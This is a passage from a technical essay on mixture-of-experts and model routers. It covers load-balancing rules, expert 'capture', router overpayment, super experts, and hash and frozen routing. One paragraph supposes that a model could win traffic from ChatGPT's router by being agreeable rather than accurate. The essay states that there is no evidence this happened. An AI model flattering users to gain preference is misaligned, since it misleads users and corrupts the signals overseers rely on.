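One of the study's tests also counts against a simple explanation based on capture. Phan and colleagues let part of the backbone train but gave every expert equal influence on it, whatever the expert's weight. The error rose by 35% to 100%, so the favoured expert's extra influence can't be the whole problem. A cleaner test would let only one expert's gradient reach the backbone, then check whether the router moves towards that expert on inputs where its forecasts are no better than the others'.

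The solution leaves the router fully trainable and puts no regulator above it. It only keeps training from changing what the router reads. This supports a narrow version of the regress argument, that one part of the design needs protection from training, but not the claim that the router's decisions must follow an unlearned rule.

### The signal that trains the router

Even a router with a protected input learns from what its experts produce. In the standard design, expert $i$'s score is $r_i^\top x$, where $r_i$ is a learned vector. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares the gradient for this vector with the gradient for $u_k$, one row of the expert's own weights:

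$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = \delta_{i,k}\,x^\top$$

Here $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers, and $\gamma_i$ depends on the expert's output. Both updates point along the input $x$. After a step of size $\eta$, the expert's score on another input $x'$ changes by $-\eta\,\gamma_i\,(x \cdot x')$, and the response of the expert's row changes by $-\eta\,\delta_{i,k}\,(x \cdot x')$. Both changes are therefore largest for inputs that resemble $x$. Over many steps, the router's vector and the expert's weights become weighted sums of the same inputs, so the paper predicts that they will come to point in similar directions.

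For the input that produced the update, this is the same feedback loop as before. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) also describes this loop for single tokens. Each step happens because the module handles that input better.

The spillover to other inputs is harder to justify. Suppose that an expert earns a higher score on recipes, and the same update raises its score on laboratory instructions, which have a similar representation but which another expert handles better. The first expert's output has then caused a change in its own favour that its performance on laboratory instructions doesn't explain. Later training would normally correct the mistake, but under top-k selection the better expert may no longer receive any laboratory instructions, so the router gets no training signal from that expert's performance on them. This possibility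 follows from the equations and is not a measured effect.

Other routers choose among complete language models, sending easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. They usually learn from records of which models answered each question correctly. *Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that several models often answer the same question correctly. If the training label names only one of them, it may credit a weak model that happened to be right. The paper's remedy is to divide the credit among all the models that answered correctly, according to how well each does on similar questions. The faulty labels bias the router, but this is not capture, because the bias comes from how people build the training data.

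User behaviour can also train a router. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the router in ChatGPT learned from when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. A model could in principle win more traffic from such a router by being more agreeable without being more accurate. That would meet the definition of capture if the system's purpose is to give good answers, though OpenAI's list of signals is not evidence that it has happened.

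### A standing preference for expensive models

Some routers favour one module almost regardless of the question. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) examine routers that choose among language models within a budget. They say a router overpays when it picks a model even though a cheaper one would have done just as well.

One of their benchmarks, RouterBench, has 11 models. As the budget grew, several routers came to send almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle that is given every model's result in advance, and breaks ties in favor of the cheaper model, sent fewer than 20% of the questions to GPT-4.

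To find the source of the preference, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into two parts:

$$S_i(x) = \bar S_i + r_i(x)$$

$\bar S_i$ is model $i$'s average score over all questions, and the residual $r_i(x)$ (here a number, not the router's vector) is the part of its score that depends on the question. If the residuals are small, a small gap in the averages can determine which model scores higher on nearly every question. Suppose an expensive model averages 0.80 and a cheap one 0.75, and the difference between their residuals is normally distributed around zero. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.025, the expensive model scores higher on about 98% of questions. If it is 0.1, the figure is about 69%.

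The researchers then measured how often each router scored an expensive model above a cheaper one that did equally well. They repeated the measurement with the averages alone, and again after giving all the models' scores the same variance.

| Router | Full score | Averages alone | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, which predicts each model's performance | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, which looks up similar past questions | 78.8% | 94.8% | 80.5% |
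| Pairwise ranking, which learns from comparisons of two models | 81.6% | 92.6% | 84.5% |

With the residuals alone, the figure was between 46.0% and 49.4% for all three routers, close to chance. The preference therefore comes from the averages. The last column also makes it unlikely that expensive models win because their scores vary more.

A simulation supported the same conclusion. Random noise in the scores produced no preference for expensive models on any of four benchmarks. A small bonus for models that had done well in training raised the preference to between 68.4% and 79.3%. When the researchers shuffled the bonuses among the models, the preference fell to about 50%.

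A strong preference for an expensive model wastes money only when a cheaper one would be good enough. A cheaper model was good enough for more than 93% of questions on RouterBench and two other benchmarks, but for only 14.2% on the fourth, MixInstruct, so the same preference led to much less overpayment there.

The preference is partly rational, because a model's average performance is useful information when the router can't predict how that model will do on a particular question. When the researchers removed the averages, the routers favoured expensive models less but often chose worse ones. Standing preferences also don't always favour the most expensive model. A router trained to name the single best model had a much weaker preference of this kind, because its averages depended on how the researchers had chosen winners and broken ties.

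This bias is a fault in how routers generalise and does not amount to capture. On RouterBench, the routers learned from stored results, and GPT-4 did not train in response to their choices. Jev 1.14, a decision model with no training for routing, also overpaid on three of the four benchmarks.

However, it could also let modules influence the router. If a provider improved its model on the questions that dominate the average, a retrained router might also send that model other questions, and the provider would gain traffic on questions its model answers no better than before. The experiments do not include a provider that adapts in this way.

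Lai and colleagues' remedy, EquiRouter, ranks models by quality and chooses the cheaper one when two are nearly equal. This changes what the router learns from without adding a regulator above it.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods, including EquiRouter, on five benchmarks. Even the best setups were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than an oracle. On a benchmark with nine models, the hard questions, which at most three models answered correctly, made up 14% of the total but accounted for 64.8% of the gap to the oracle. The routers kept choosing generally strong models for these questions, even though the correct answers came from a wider spread of models. Eight routers gained only 1.24 points on average from about 13 times as much training data, larger text encoders and more extensive training.

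On a measure that combines accuracy with cost, EquiRouter averaged 26.36, almost the same as a simple nearest-neighbour method's 26.34. The measure doesn't isolate overpayment, so EquiRouter may still do better at the narrower task it was built for. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers fall back on models' average strength because the question alone contains too little information to predict which model will answer it correctly. If so, routers have standing preferences because they lack better information, and the cause need not be the modules or a faulty regulator.

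### Router preference and expert merit

A mixture-of-experts router inside a language model can also rank its experts poorly. Such a router uses the same scores to choose which experts run and to decide how much each one counts. *Beyond Routing* (Li, August 2026) tested for poor ranking by separating these two jobs.

Li left the router's selection of experts unchanged. For each sampled token, he gave the selected experts' combined weight to each of them in turn and recorded the effect on the model's prediction error. He then checked whether the router's top-scored expert was the one that worked best alone.

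| Model and text | Experts selected per token | Samples | Router's top choice was best | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, WikiText | 8 | 128 | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WikiText | 6 | 24 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, C4 | 6 | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

(WikiText and C4 are collections of encyclopedia articles and web pages.)

The two DeepSeek-V2-Lite results are only three and four hits out of 24, and four hits are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 36%. The OLMoE result is more reliable, and there the correlation between the router's ranking and the experts' measured value was only 0.03.

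The test doesn't show whether the router selected the right group of experts, since Li never tried the ones it left out. Li also tested each expert alone, whereas the router sets weights for a mixture. An expert could be a poor substitute for the whole group and still merit a large weight within it.

Li did find that better weights were possible. He added a small trained component to OLMoE that adjusts the weights of the selected experts, and kept the rest of the model frozen. When he trained it on both WikiText and C4, it lowered the prediction error on both and on a third collection not used in training. A version trained on WikiText alone made the model worse on C4. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the component helped on the other two collections but made no clear difference on C4.

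The mismatch is not evidence of capture, because Li changed the weights and not the experts, so the test can't show whether an expert's behaviour had raised its score above what it deserved. One result on OLMoE suggests a simpler reason, which is that the information needed to correct the router is available during training but mostly missing when the router selects an expert. The gradient of the later prediction error identified the best expert in about half of cases, but computing it requires knowing the text that follows. Predictors that Li trained to estimate an expert's value without that knowledge did little better than chance.

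The added component is relevant to the regress argument because it is a learned part that corrects a learned router. It worked without a further regulator above it, but everything below it was frozen while it trained, and a small penalty kept its weights close to the router's.

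## Fixed balancing rules and what they fail to protect

Engineers who train large mixture-of-experts models usually regulate the router with a rule that counts the tokens each expert receives and pushes the counts towards equality. They rarely put a second learned component above the router. Training does not alter the rule, so it could be the unlearned stopping point in the regress argument. Such rules keep load fairly even, but an expert can receive an ordinary share of the tokens and still affect the model far more than the others do. Token counts do not measure that influence.

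### A penalty for uneven load

The most common rule adds a penalty to the training loss. For a layer with $N$ experts, the penalty is

$$\alpha N \sum_i f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s load, $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives that expert over all tokens (including those it sends elsewhere), and $\alpha$ is a coefficient that designers choose. If four experts have loads of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the same average weights, the penalty is $1.2\alpha$. If every load and average weight is 0.25, the penalty is $\alpha$.

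*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes equal load as the minimum of this penalty, which is true only if the average weights follow the loads. Suppose a router gives the first of two experts a weight of 0.51 on 60% of tokens and almost nothing on the rest. That expert then has 60% of the load but only about 31% of the average weight, and the penalty is about $0.92\alpha$, lower than at perfect balance. This matters little in practice because gradient descent still pushes hardest against the busiest expert. The loads are counts, which change in jumps and have no gradient, so gradient descent treats them as constants and adjusts only the weights.

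The penalty works directly against the feedback loop described earlier. If every expert runs on an input, the penalty changes the rate at which expert $i$'s score moves from $p_i(\bar g - g_i)$ to

$$p_i\left[(\bar g - g_i) + \alpha N(\bar f - f_i)\right]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average load, weighted by the router's weights for that input. Suppose one of eight experts has half the load and the others share the rest equally. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that expert's score falls unless shifting weight to it would reduce the loss by more than about 0.034 per unit of weight. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the hurdle is 0.0034. The coefficient therefore determines how large a real advantage the penalty can override.

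This makes $\alpha$ hard to choose. Wang, Gao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.01 in a language model in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Small values led to collapse, while large ones kept the load even but made the model worse at predicting text. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes the harm to gradients from the balancing loss that conflict with specialisation. Kiselev tested a slightly different form of penalty in a small network that ran one expert per input. Weak penalties barely changed the load, but above a certain strength the load became much more even and the error fell too.

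Designers who use this rule fix what it measures, its target and usually its coefficient. The router learns to balance the load during training, and it can end up with an uneven load if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

### Caps and forced assignments

Other rules act on the assignment itself. A capacity limit sets the largest number of tokens an expert may process in a batch. If a batch has 800 tokens and each goes to one of eight experts, an equal load is 100 tokens per expert, and a designer might set the limit at 125. If the router sends 400 tokens to one expert, 275 of them exceed the limit, and in some designs those tokens skip the layer.

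A cap limits how many tokens each expert can receive but does not guarantee that it receives any. The router could send 125 tokens to each of six experts, 50 to a seventh and none to the eighth without exceeding the cap. The scores that produced the imbalance also stay the same unless the loss from skipped tokens or a separate penalty changes them.

Balanced assignment removes this freedom. Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced a version called BASE layers in 2021. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) describes the underlying problem as choosing the assignment with the highest total score among those that give every expert the same number of tokens. Suppose four tokens give expert A scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and give expert B scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary routing would send all four to A. The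 balanced solution sends the first two to A, where its lead is largest, and the others to B, which lowers the total score from 3.0 to 2.4.

The load is now fixed, but training still determines the scores and therefore which tokens each expert gets. The drawback is the computation needed to find the assignment. Lewis and colleagues used an approximate auction, and Han and Zhong advise against running a procedure with many steps in every layer for every batch.

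Zhou and colleagues proposed expert choice in 2022. Each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it, instead of each token choosing its experts. *Function Over Form* (2026) notes that this guarantees perfect balance but leaks information in language models that predict text from left to right. Whether an expert takes a token depends on the scores of later tokens competing for the same places, so the assignment contains information about the text that follows.

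Wang and colleagues calculated how much could leak. If a token goes to $K$ of $N$ experts on average and $R = K/N$, a layer can leak more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and two per token, that is about 5.6 bits per layer, or 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15. A model could therefore learn to predict text partly from its own routing, a shortcut that fails when the model has to write text and the later tokens don't exist yet.

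### A bias that adapts by a fixed law

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, proposed a rule that avoids both the leak and the extra gradient. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero and applies to every token. The router selects the experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the expert's score for the token. After each batch, every bias changes as follows:

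$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar c$ is the mean over all experts. An expert's bias rises by $u$ if its count was below the mean, falls by $u$ if it was above, and otherwise stays the same. The researchers settled on $u = 0.001$.

A small example shows how this works, using a larger step of $u = 0.05$ to keep the example short. Four experts, A to D, share a batch of eight tokens, and each token goes to one expert, so an equal load is two tokens per expert. Every batch has the same scores. The table gives the scores that matter; all others are 0.30 or lower.

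| Tokens | Highest score | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 0.90 and 0.80 | None close |
| 3 | A, 0.60 | D, 0.52 |
| 4 | A, 0.60 | C, 0.45 |
| 5 | A, 0.60 | D, 0.38 |
| 6 and 7 | B, 0.80 and 0.70 | None close |
| 8 | C, 0.70 | None close |

The biases and loads then develop like this:

| Batch | Biases of A, B, C, D | Loads of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 1, 0 |
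| 2 | −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.05 | 4, 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | −0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.10 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| 4 | −0.15, 0, 0.10, 0.15 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

In the second batch, token 3 moves to D, because D's 0.52 plus 0.05 exceeds A's 0.60 minus 0.05. Token 4 moves to C in the third batch, and token 5 moves to D in the fourth. All four loads then equal the mean, so the biases stop changing. A keeps the two tokens on which its lead was largest.

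The biases change throughout training, but gradient descent on the task loss treats them as constants. The designers fix the count, the target, the step size and the update rule. Gradient descent still trains the scores and the experts, and the biases affect that training by determining which tokens each expert learns from. In the example, D now trains on token 5, which the router scored much higher for A.

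The bias changes which experts are selected but not the weights on their outputs. When D processes token 5, the layer multiplies D's output by the original score of 0.38, not by the biased score of 0.53 that got D selected. Experts with equal loads can therefore differ in influence. In the final batch, A and D have equal loads, but A's outputs have almost twice the total weight of D's, at 1.70 (0.90 plus 0.80) compared with 0.90.

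The same separation allows a mild kind of capture. Suppose training raised A's scores by 0.05 on every token without making A more useful. The update law would eventually lower A's bias enough to restore the balance, so A would gain no tokens. But the layer would still multiply A's outputs by the higher scores, which the bias doesn't affect, so those outputs would keep their added weight.

### How well the bias method holds its target

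Wang and colleagues compared their bias rule with the balance penalty in two language models. They measured balance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an equal share, averaged over layers. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the excess was 72% with the penalty and 4% with the bias. In one with 3 billion, it was 52% and 4%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was also slightly lower with the bias, at 9.50 rather than 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 rather than 7.97 in the larger.

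With a step size of $u = 0.0001$, the biases adjusted too slowly early in training, and with $u = 0.01$ they fluctuated later. A variant that moved each bias in proportion to the error balanced the load slightly better but did not improve perplexity.

Han and Zhong's analysis helps explain why such a simple rule works. They start from the balanced-assignment problem and treat each bias as a correction that lowers a busy expert's score and raises an idle one's. Each token then goes wherever its adjusted score is best. This is a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the assignment and updating the corrections. DeepSeek's rule makes one update per batch instead of solving the whole problem each time.

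Han and Zhong prove that if the scores stay constant from batch to batch, tokens move only from overloaded to underloaded experts, and loads that come close enough to balance stay close. For scores that vary at random, they show that the total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But this result requires step sizes that shrink over time, whereas DeepSeek's rule moves every bias by the same $u$ however small the error. The theory therefore helps explain why the method works but does not guarantee that it converges when training a real model.

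*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original balancing rule failed to preserve ideal balance while a model trained on brain scans. The researchers made each step proportional to the error, shifted the biases so that they always averaged zero, and limited their size. Because the update law was fixed, the system could not have made these changes itself, so people had to notice the problem and rewrite the rule.

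DeepSeek nonetheless used the bias method at very large scale, in V3 and again in V4, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The first few layers of V4 use hash routing, in which a fixed function of the token picks the experts. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4 also uses a slight balance penalty within each sequence of text to prevent extreme imbalance. A bias based on the whole batch cannot guarantee that any one sequence spreads its tokens evenly, and whether each sequence should do so is a separate design choice.

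### Which tokens the count includes

Large models train on many processors at once, and each processor may hold only a few sequences at a time. Many training programs calculate the balance penalty from the load on each processor separately. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of using the load across the whole batch instead.

Suppose one processor holds computer code and another holds the same number of tokens of fiction. The router splits the code equally between experts A and B, and the fiction equally between C and D. Across both processors, each expert has a quarter of the load, so the penalty is $\alpha$, its value at perfect balance. On each processor alone, two experts have half the load each and the others have none, so the penalty is $2\alpha$. Computing the penalty separately on each processor therefore discourages the specialisation designers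 usually want.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and varied how many sequences they counted. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model and rule | Sequences in the count | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, penalty | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.63 → 43.48 | 13.57 → 15.31 |
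| 3.4 billion, bias method | 4 → 512 | 8.521 → 8.080 | 41.30 → 42.74 | 12.43 → 14.18 |
| 15 billion, penalty | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 59.99 → 60.78 | 48.07 → 54.28 |
| 43 billion, penalty | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 54.98 → 57.30 | 42.08 → 46.32 |

Every measure improved when the rules counted more sequences. Perplexity improved most under the bias method, but even with 512 sequences it was slightly worse than under the penalty. The advantage Wang and colleagues reported for the bias method thus depends on the setting, and may partly depend on how many sequences each rule counts.

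Specialisation also changed. With small counts, no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and the experts' shares were mostly similar across subjects. With the larger count, many experts processed more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. These shares add up to more than 100% because each token goes to several experts. The researchers acknowledge that they based this analysis mainly on how often the router selects each expert and did not test specialisation more rigorously.

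A larger count also contains more tokens, which makes the load estimate less noisy. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers drew a random sample from the whole batch, no bigger than the small count. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with the full count, so the variety of the text explains nearly all of the gain.

Weakening the penalty did not have the same effect. With four sequences in the count, cutting $\alpha$ to an eighth of its usual value changed perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. The timing of the switch to a larger count mattered more. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity ended at 7.199 with a count of 512 sequences from the start, 7.383 with a count of two throughout, and 7.283 when the researchers switched from two to 512 at step 10,000. Much of the harm from the small count apparently occurred in the first tenth of training, when the router's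 choices were settling.

The larger count slowed training of the biggest model by 5.8%, mostly because the load on individual processors became less even. Adding back a very weak penalty on local counts reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795, so the best rule for the hardware differs slightly from the best rule for the model.

### Experts that become alike

Balance penalties may also make the experts more alike. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines this in models learning narrower tasks after general training. The penalty doesn't contain the experts' parameters, so it can affect them only by changing which tokens they receive. If it keeps the load balanced by sending similar tokens to every expert, the experts learn similar things and lose their separate roles. The router then has fewer differences between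 experts to respond to, and its weights become more uniform. This is roughly the reverse of the loop that leads to collapse.

The researchers kept the balance penalty and added two terms to the loss. One penalises experts for producing similar outputs on the same token. The other rewards variation in the router's weights, so that each expert has high weights on some tokens and low weights on others. They report that overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, benchmark scores rose by up to 23.79% relative to models with only the balance penalty, and the load stayed about as even as before.

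*Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) raises two objections to work of this kind. First, the evidence comes from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to training from scratch. Second, outputs that point in different directions don't prove that the experts have specialised usefully. The best degree of specialisation is also unknown.

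### The same experts in every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that different subjects did not mostly rely on different experts in three open language models. This suggests that balancing rules did not encourage a division of labour by subject in these models. The researchers sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. For each layer and domain, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them. They then compared the top-ranked experts across domains, using the same number of experts as the router selects per token.

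The overlap was about 0.87 in each model, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no experts in common. Two sets of eight that share seven members have an overlap of 0.78, so most pairs of domains had nearly the same top experts. Random sets of eight out of 64 would overlap by roughly 0.07. The paper calls the experts that consistently rank highly across domains a "standing committee" and reports that they receive most of the router's weight. One of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has two shared experts that run on every token, but a committee still formed among its other experts.

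The method may exaggerate the overlap. By default, the researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If all the questions end with the same wording, the routing at that point would look similar whatever the subject. An average over a whole domain can also hide differences between individual tokens.

The paper also suggests that balance penalties may hold back training by working against this natural concentration. That does not follow from the evidence, because the researchers examined finished models and trained none without a penalty. The committee could exist because of the penalty, despite it or independently of it. The measurements do indicate that the router can give most of its weight to the same few experts across many subjects, even in the kind of model normally trained with a balancing rule.

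A committee also does not prove capture. According to the paper, its members handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, which every subject needs, while less central experts handle specialised knowledge. If so, the committee's members may carry more weight because they are more useful.

### A few experts that the model cannot lose

A stronger test of an expert's influence is to remove it and see what happens. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts whose outputs contain extremely large values. They found one to ten of these "super experts" in each model and made the model skip them whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts. The benchmarks differ from row to row.

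| Model | Experts skipped | Average score, full model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |

On a set of mathematics problems, a reasoning model without its super experts repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit.

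The cause is a pattern called an attention sink, which Transformers rely on. Later tokens often direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it has little meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token. For that token, they output huge values, which pass through the later layers and attract attention. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the sinks lost roughly 90% of their attention.

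On other tokens, the router spreads its scores more evenly over the experts, so a super expert can have an ordinary load. The first token in a sequence of 4,096 makes up only 0.02% of the count, and even an exact load count would therefore barely reflect the work that makes these experts indispensable.

DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, which Han and Zhong say the company trained with the bias method. The method may have kept the load even across thousands of experts, but R1 could hardly solve a problem without ten of them.

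Removing an expert from a finished model measures how much that model depends on it, but a different model might not need a similar expert. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a modified form of attention called Softpick eliminates both the sinks and the extreme values without making a model less capable. The developers of LongCat-Flash, another mixture-of-experts model, added penalties during training to suppress them. Designers can add a fixed rule for this form of concentration too, but only after someone has discovered it and found a quantity to penalise.

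These findings don't amount to capture either. The super experts clearly help the model as it stands, and the researchers did not test whether altering one of them would make the router favour it without benefiting the model as a whole.

### Load as a stand-in for influence

Defenders of these rules can reply that engineers chose to balance load mainly because of hardware. Large models keep different experts on different processors, and each layer must wait for the busiest one. Token counts measure this problem well. A rule that keeps processors busy can therefore work as intended even if the model depends heavily on three experts.

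The reply is largely right, but efficiency was not the only purpose. Qiu and colleagues also aim to prevent a few experts from getting most of the training and dominating the layer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same penalty has to serve both purposes even though they differ, since a model may need some experts more than others while the hardware runs best with equal loads. Load is a reasonable measure of whether an expert gets the chance to learn, but not of how much the expert affects the result.

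This weakens the regress argument's case for fixed rules, because the argument is about influence. Existing fixed rules show that an unlearned regulator can hold load near a target without another regulator above it. They would show the same for influence only if load tracked influence closely, and the super experts show that it need not.

A better measure could start with the size of each expert's weighted output, $p_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, averaged over tokens. This would capture differences in weight like the one between A and D in the earlier example, as well as the extreme outputs of super experts. But a large output may have no effect on the answer, such as when a later layer doesn't use it.

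Removing experts measures their effect directly, though the result depends on the evaluation. Removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts raised its perplexity on encyclopedia text only from 3.33 to 5.18, but reduced its scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems to zero. Removing experts one at a time can also miss their shared influence. If two experts can substitute for each other, removing either one has no effect, but removing both may severely damage the model's performance.

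Even an accurate measure of influence would not settle how influence should be distributed. Equal influence would be a strange target if one expert handles grammar and another chemistry. Detecting capture would still require the kind of intervention described earlier. The measure also would not show whether the router had picked the right experts for each input. Xu and colleagues treat balanced load, specialisation and the quality of each routing choice as distinct properties.

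Testing every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B separately would also take 6,144 extra evaluations each time, far too many to repeat throughout training. A designer who wanted to regulate influence would probably need an estimate that takes less computation, and the obvious way to get one is to train a predictor. Li's attempts to predict an expert's value before the following text was known did little better than chance. With a good predictor, the regulator would again depend on a trained component, and the regress argument would apply to that component too.

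## Routers that are fixed, frozen or updated late

A router with fixed balancing rules can still learn. On a stricter reading of the regress argument, the router should not learn either, so that nothing the experts do can change where inputs go. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2021, often with little loss of accuracy. But a router whose parameters never change can still be unbalanced, and its experts can still influence it.

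### Hash routing

Stephen Roller and colleagues introduced hash layers in 2021. Before training starts, the designer builds a table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to an expert, and the layer runs whichever expert the table lists for each token. The surrounding words don't affect this choice, but the expert still receives the usual representation, which reflects them, and trains as normal.

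In the balanced version, the designer counts how often each token occurs in the training text. Starting with the most common token, the designer assigns each one to the expert with the smallest load so far. Suppose there are two experts and four tokens, which make up 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the text. The first token goes to expert A and the second to B. The third also goes to B, because B's load is 25% and A's is 40%. The fourth goes to A. The final loads are 55% for A and 45% for B.

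The method can't split a token between experts. With 64 experts, an equal share is about 1.6% of the text, so a word that makes up 5% of the text gives its expert more than three times an equal share.

In hash routing, a fixed table assigns tokens to experts. No expert can alter the table, so none can capture the selection. But the table routes "bank" the same way in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Grouter* and add that a table can't set the weights for combining the experts' outputs. When they tested hash routing, they used a trainable router for the weights, so an expert could still gain some influence through a larger weight, though not through more tokens.

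In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues studied how learned and hash routing scale in language models. Models with hash routing kept improving as they gained experts, but the best learned method, which included a balancing step, still performed better.

### Random routers that never train

A frozen random router is a standard router that keeps its random initial parameters throughout training. The experts and the rest of the network train as usual.

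Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, compared this design with a learned router and with one whose parameters they redrew at every training step. They built small language models with four experts per layer, two of which ran on each input. Some models routed each token separately, while in others each layer sent a whole sequence to the same two experts. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

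| Training text and unit of routing | Frozen | Learned | Redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages, sequence | 24.590 | 24.980 | 26.429 |
| English web pages, token | 22.687 | 22.632 | 26.879 |
| Wikipedia in four languages, sequence | 10.601 | 10.666 | 11.685 |
| Wikipedia in four languages, token | 9.810 | 9.907 | 11.752 |

The frozen router did slightly better in three of the four settings, but the researchers had the resources for only one run of each, so it is safest to treat the result as a tie. The redrawn router did about as badly as an ordinary network of the same depth with no extra experts, which scored 26.195 on the English text. Giving the experts a consistent stream of inputs apparently mattered more than training the router.

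Fan and colleagues also tried assigning experts by hand, giving each of the four languages its own. Perplexity was 11.716, worse than the 11.605 of a learned router that also made one choice for the whole network. The hand-set assignment of Mittal and colleagues did much better, but it matched rules they had written themselves.

Fan and colleagues explain the tie by noting that the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent tokens, can adapt to the frozen router. For example, suppose the frozen vectors for two experts are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a token's representation is (0.2, 0.5). The experts' scores are −0.3 and 0.3, so the token goes to the second expert. If training moves the representation to (0.6, 0.5), the scores become 0.1 and −0.1, and the token switches to the first expert even though the router hasn't changed.

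Freezing a router does not stop its experts from influencing its scores. In the two-expert model of Phan and colleagues, training the representation raises the leading expert's score even if the router's weights never change. Freezing removes only the additional rise from training the router.

A random router can work if it is there from the start, but swapping one in later may ruin the model. In Fan's experiment, the experts learned alongside the frozen router. Carlos Riquelme and colleagues reported in 2021 that an image classifier got worse when they replaced its trained routers with random ones. By then, its experts had already specialised in the inputs their old routers sent them. Xu, Hu and colleagues observed the same difference within training. The model tolerated random routing introduced after 1,000 steps, but the loss spiked when they introduced it later.

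### Reading the scores from the representation

Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, removed the separate router. In a layer with eight experts, they used eight of the numbers in each token's hidden representation directly as the experts' scores. This is the same as a frozen router in which each expert's vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. The model learns where to send tokens only in the layers that produce those eight numbers.

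The comparison covers several versions of a small language model, all with two experts active per token and no balancing penalty. WikiText is used to measure perplexity, and HellaSwag to test common sense. The evenness column gives the entropy of the load across experts, averaged over layers and scaled so that 1 means equal load.

| Router | WikiText (lower is better) | HellaSwag (higher is better) | Evenness of load | Busiest expert's share |
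|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26.7 | 38.5% | 0.617 | 45.3% |
| Frozen random | 27.0 | 38.9% | 0.648 | 44.9% |
| Self-Routing | 27.4 | 39.0% | 0.724 | 37.7% |
| Redrawn on every pass | 34.6 | 32.8% | – | – |
| No experts | 33.6 | 33.3% | – | – |

Accuracy was again nearly the same for the first three designs. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three random starts, Self-Routing remained close to the learned router in validation loss, a little worse on WikiText and a little better on the other four tests. Their largest models were small by current standards, and they don't claim that learned routers are unnecessary in general.

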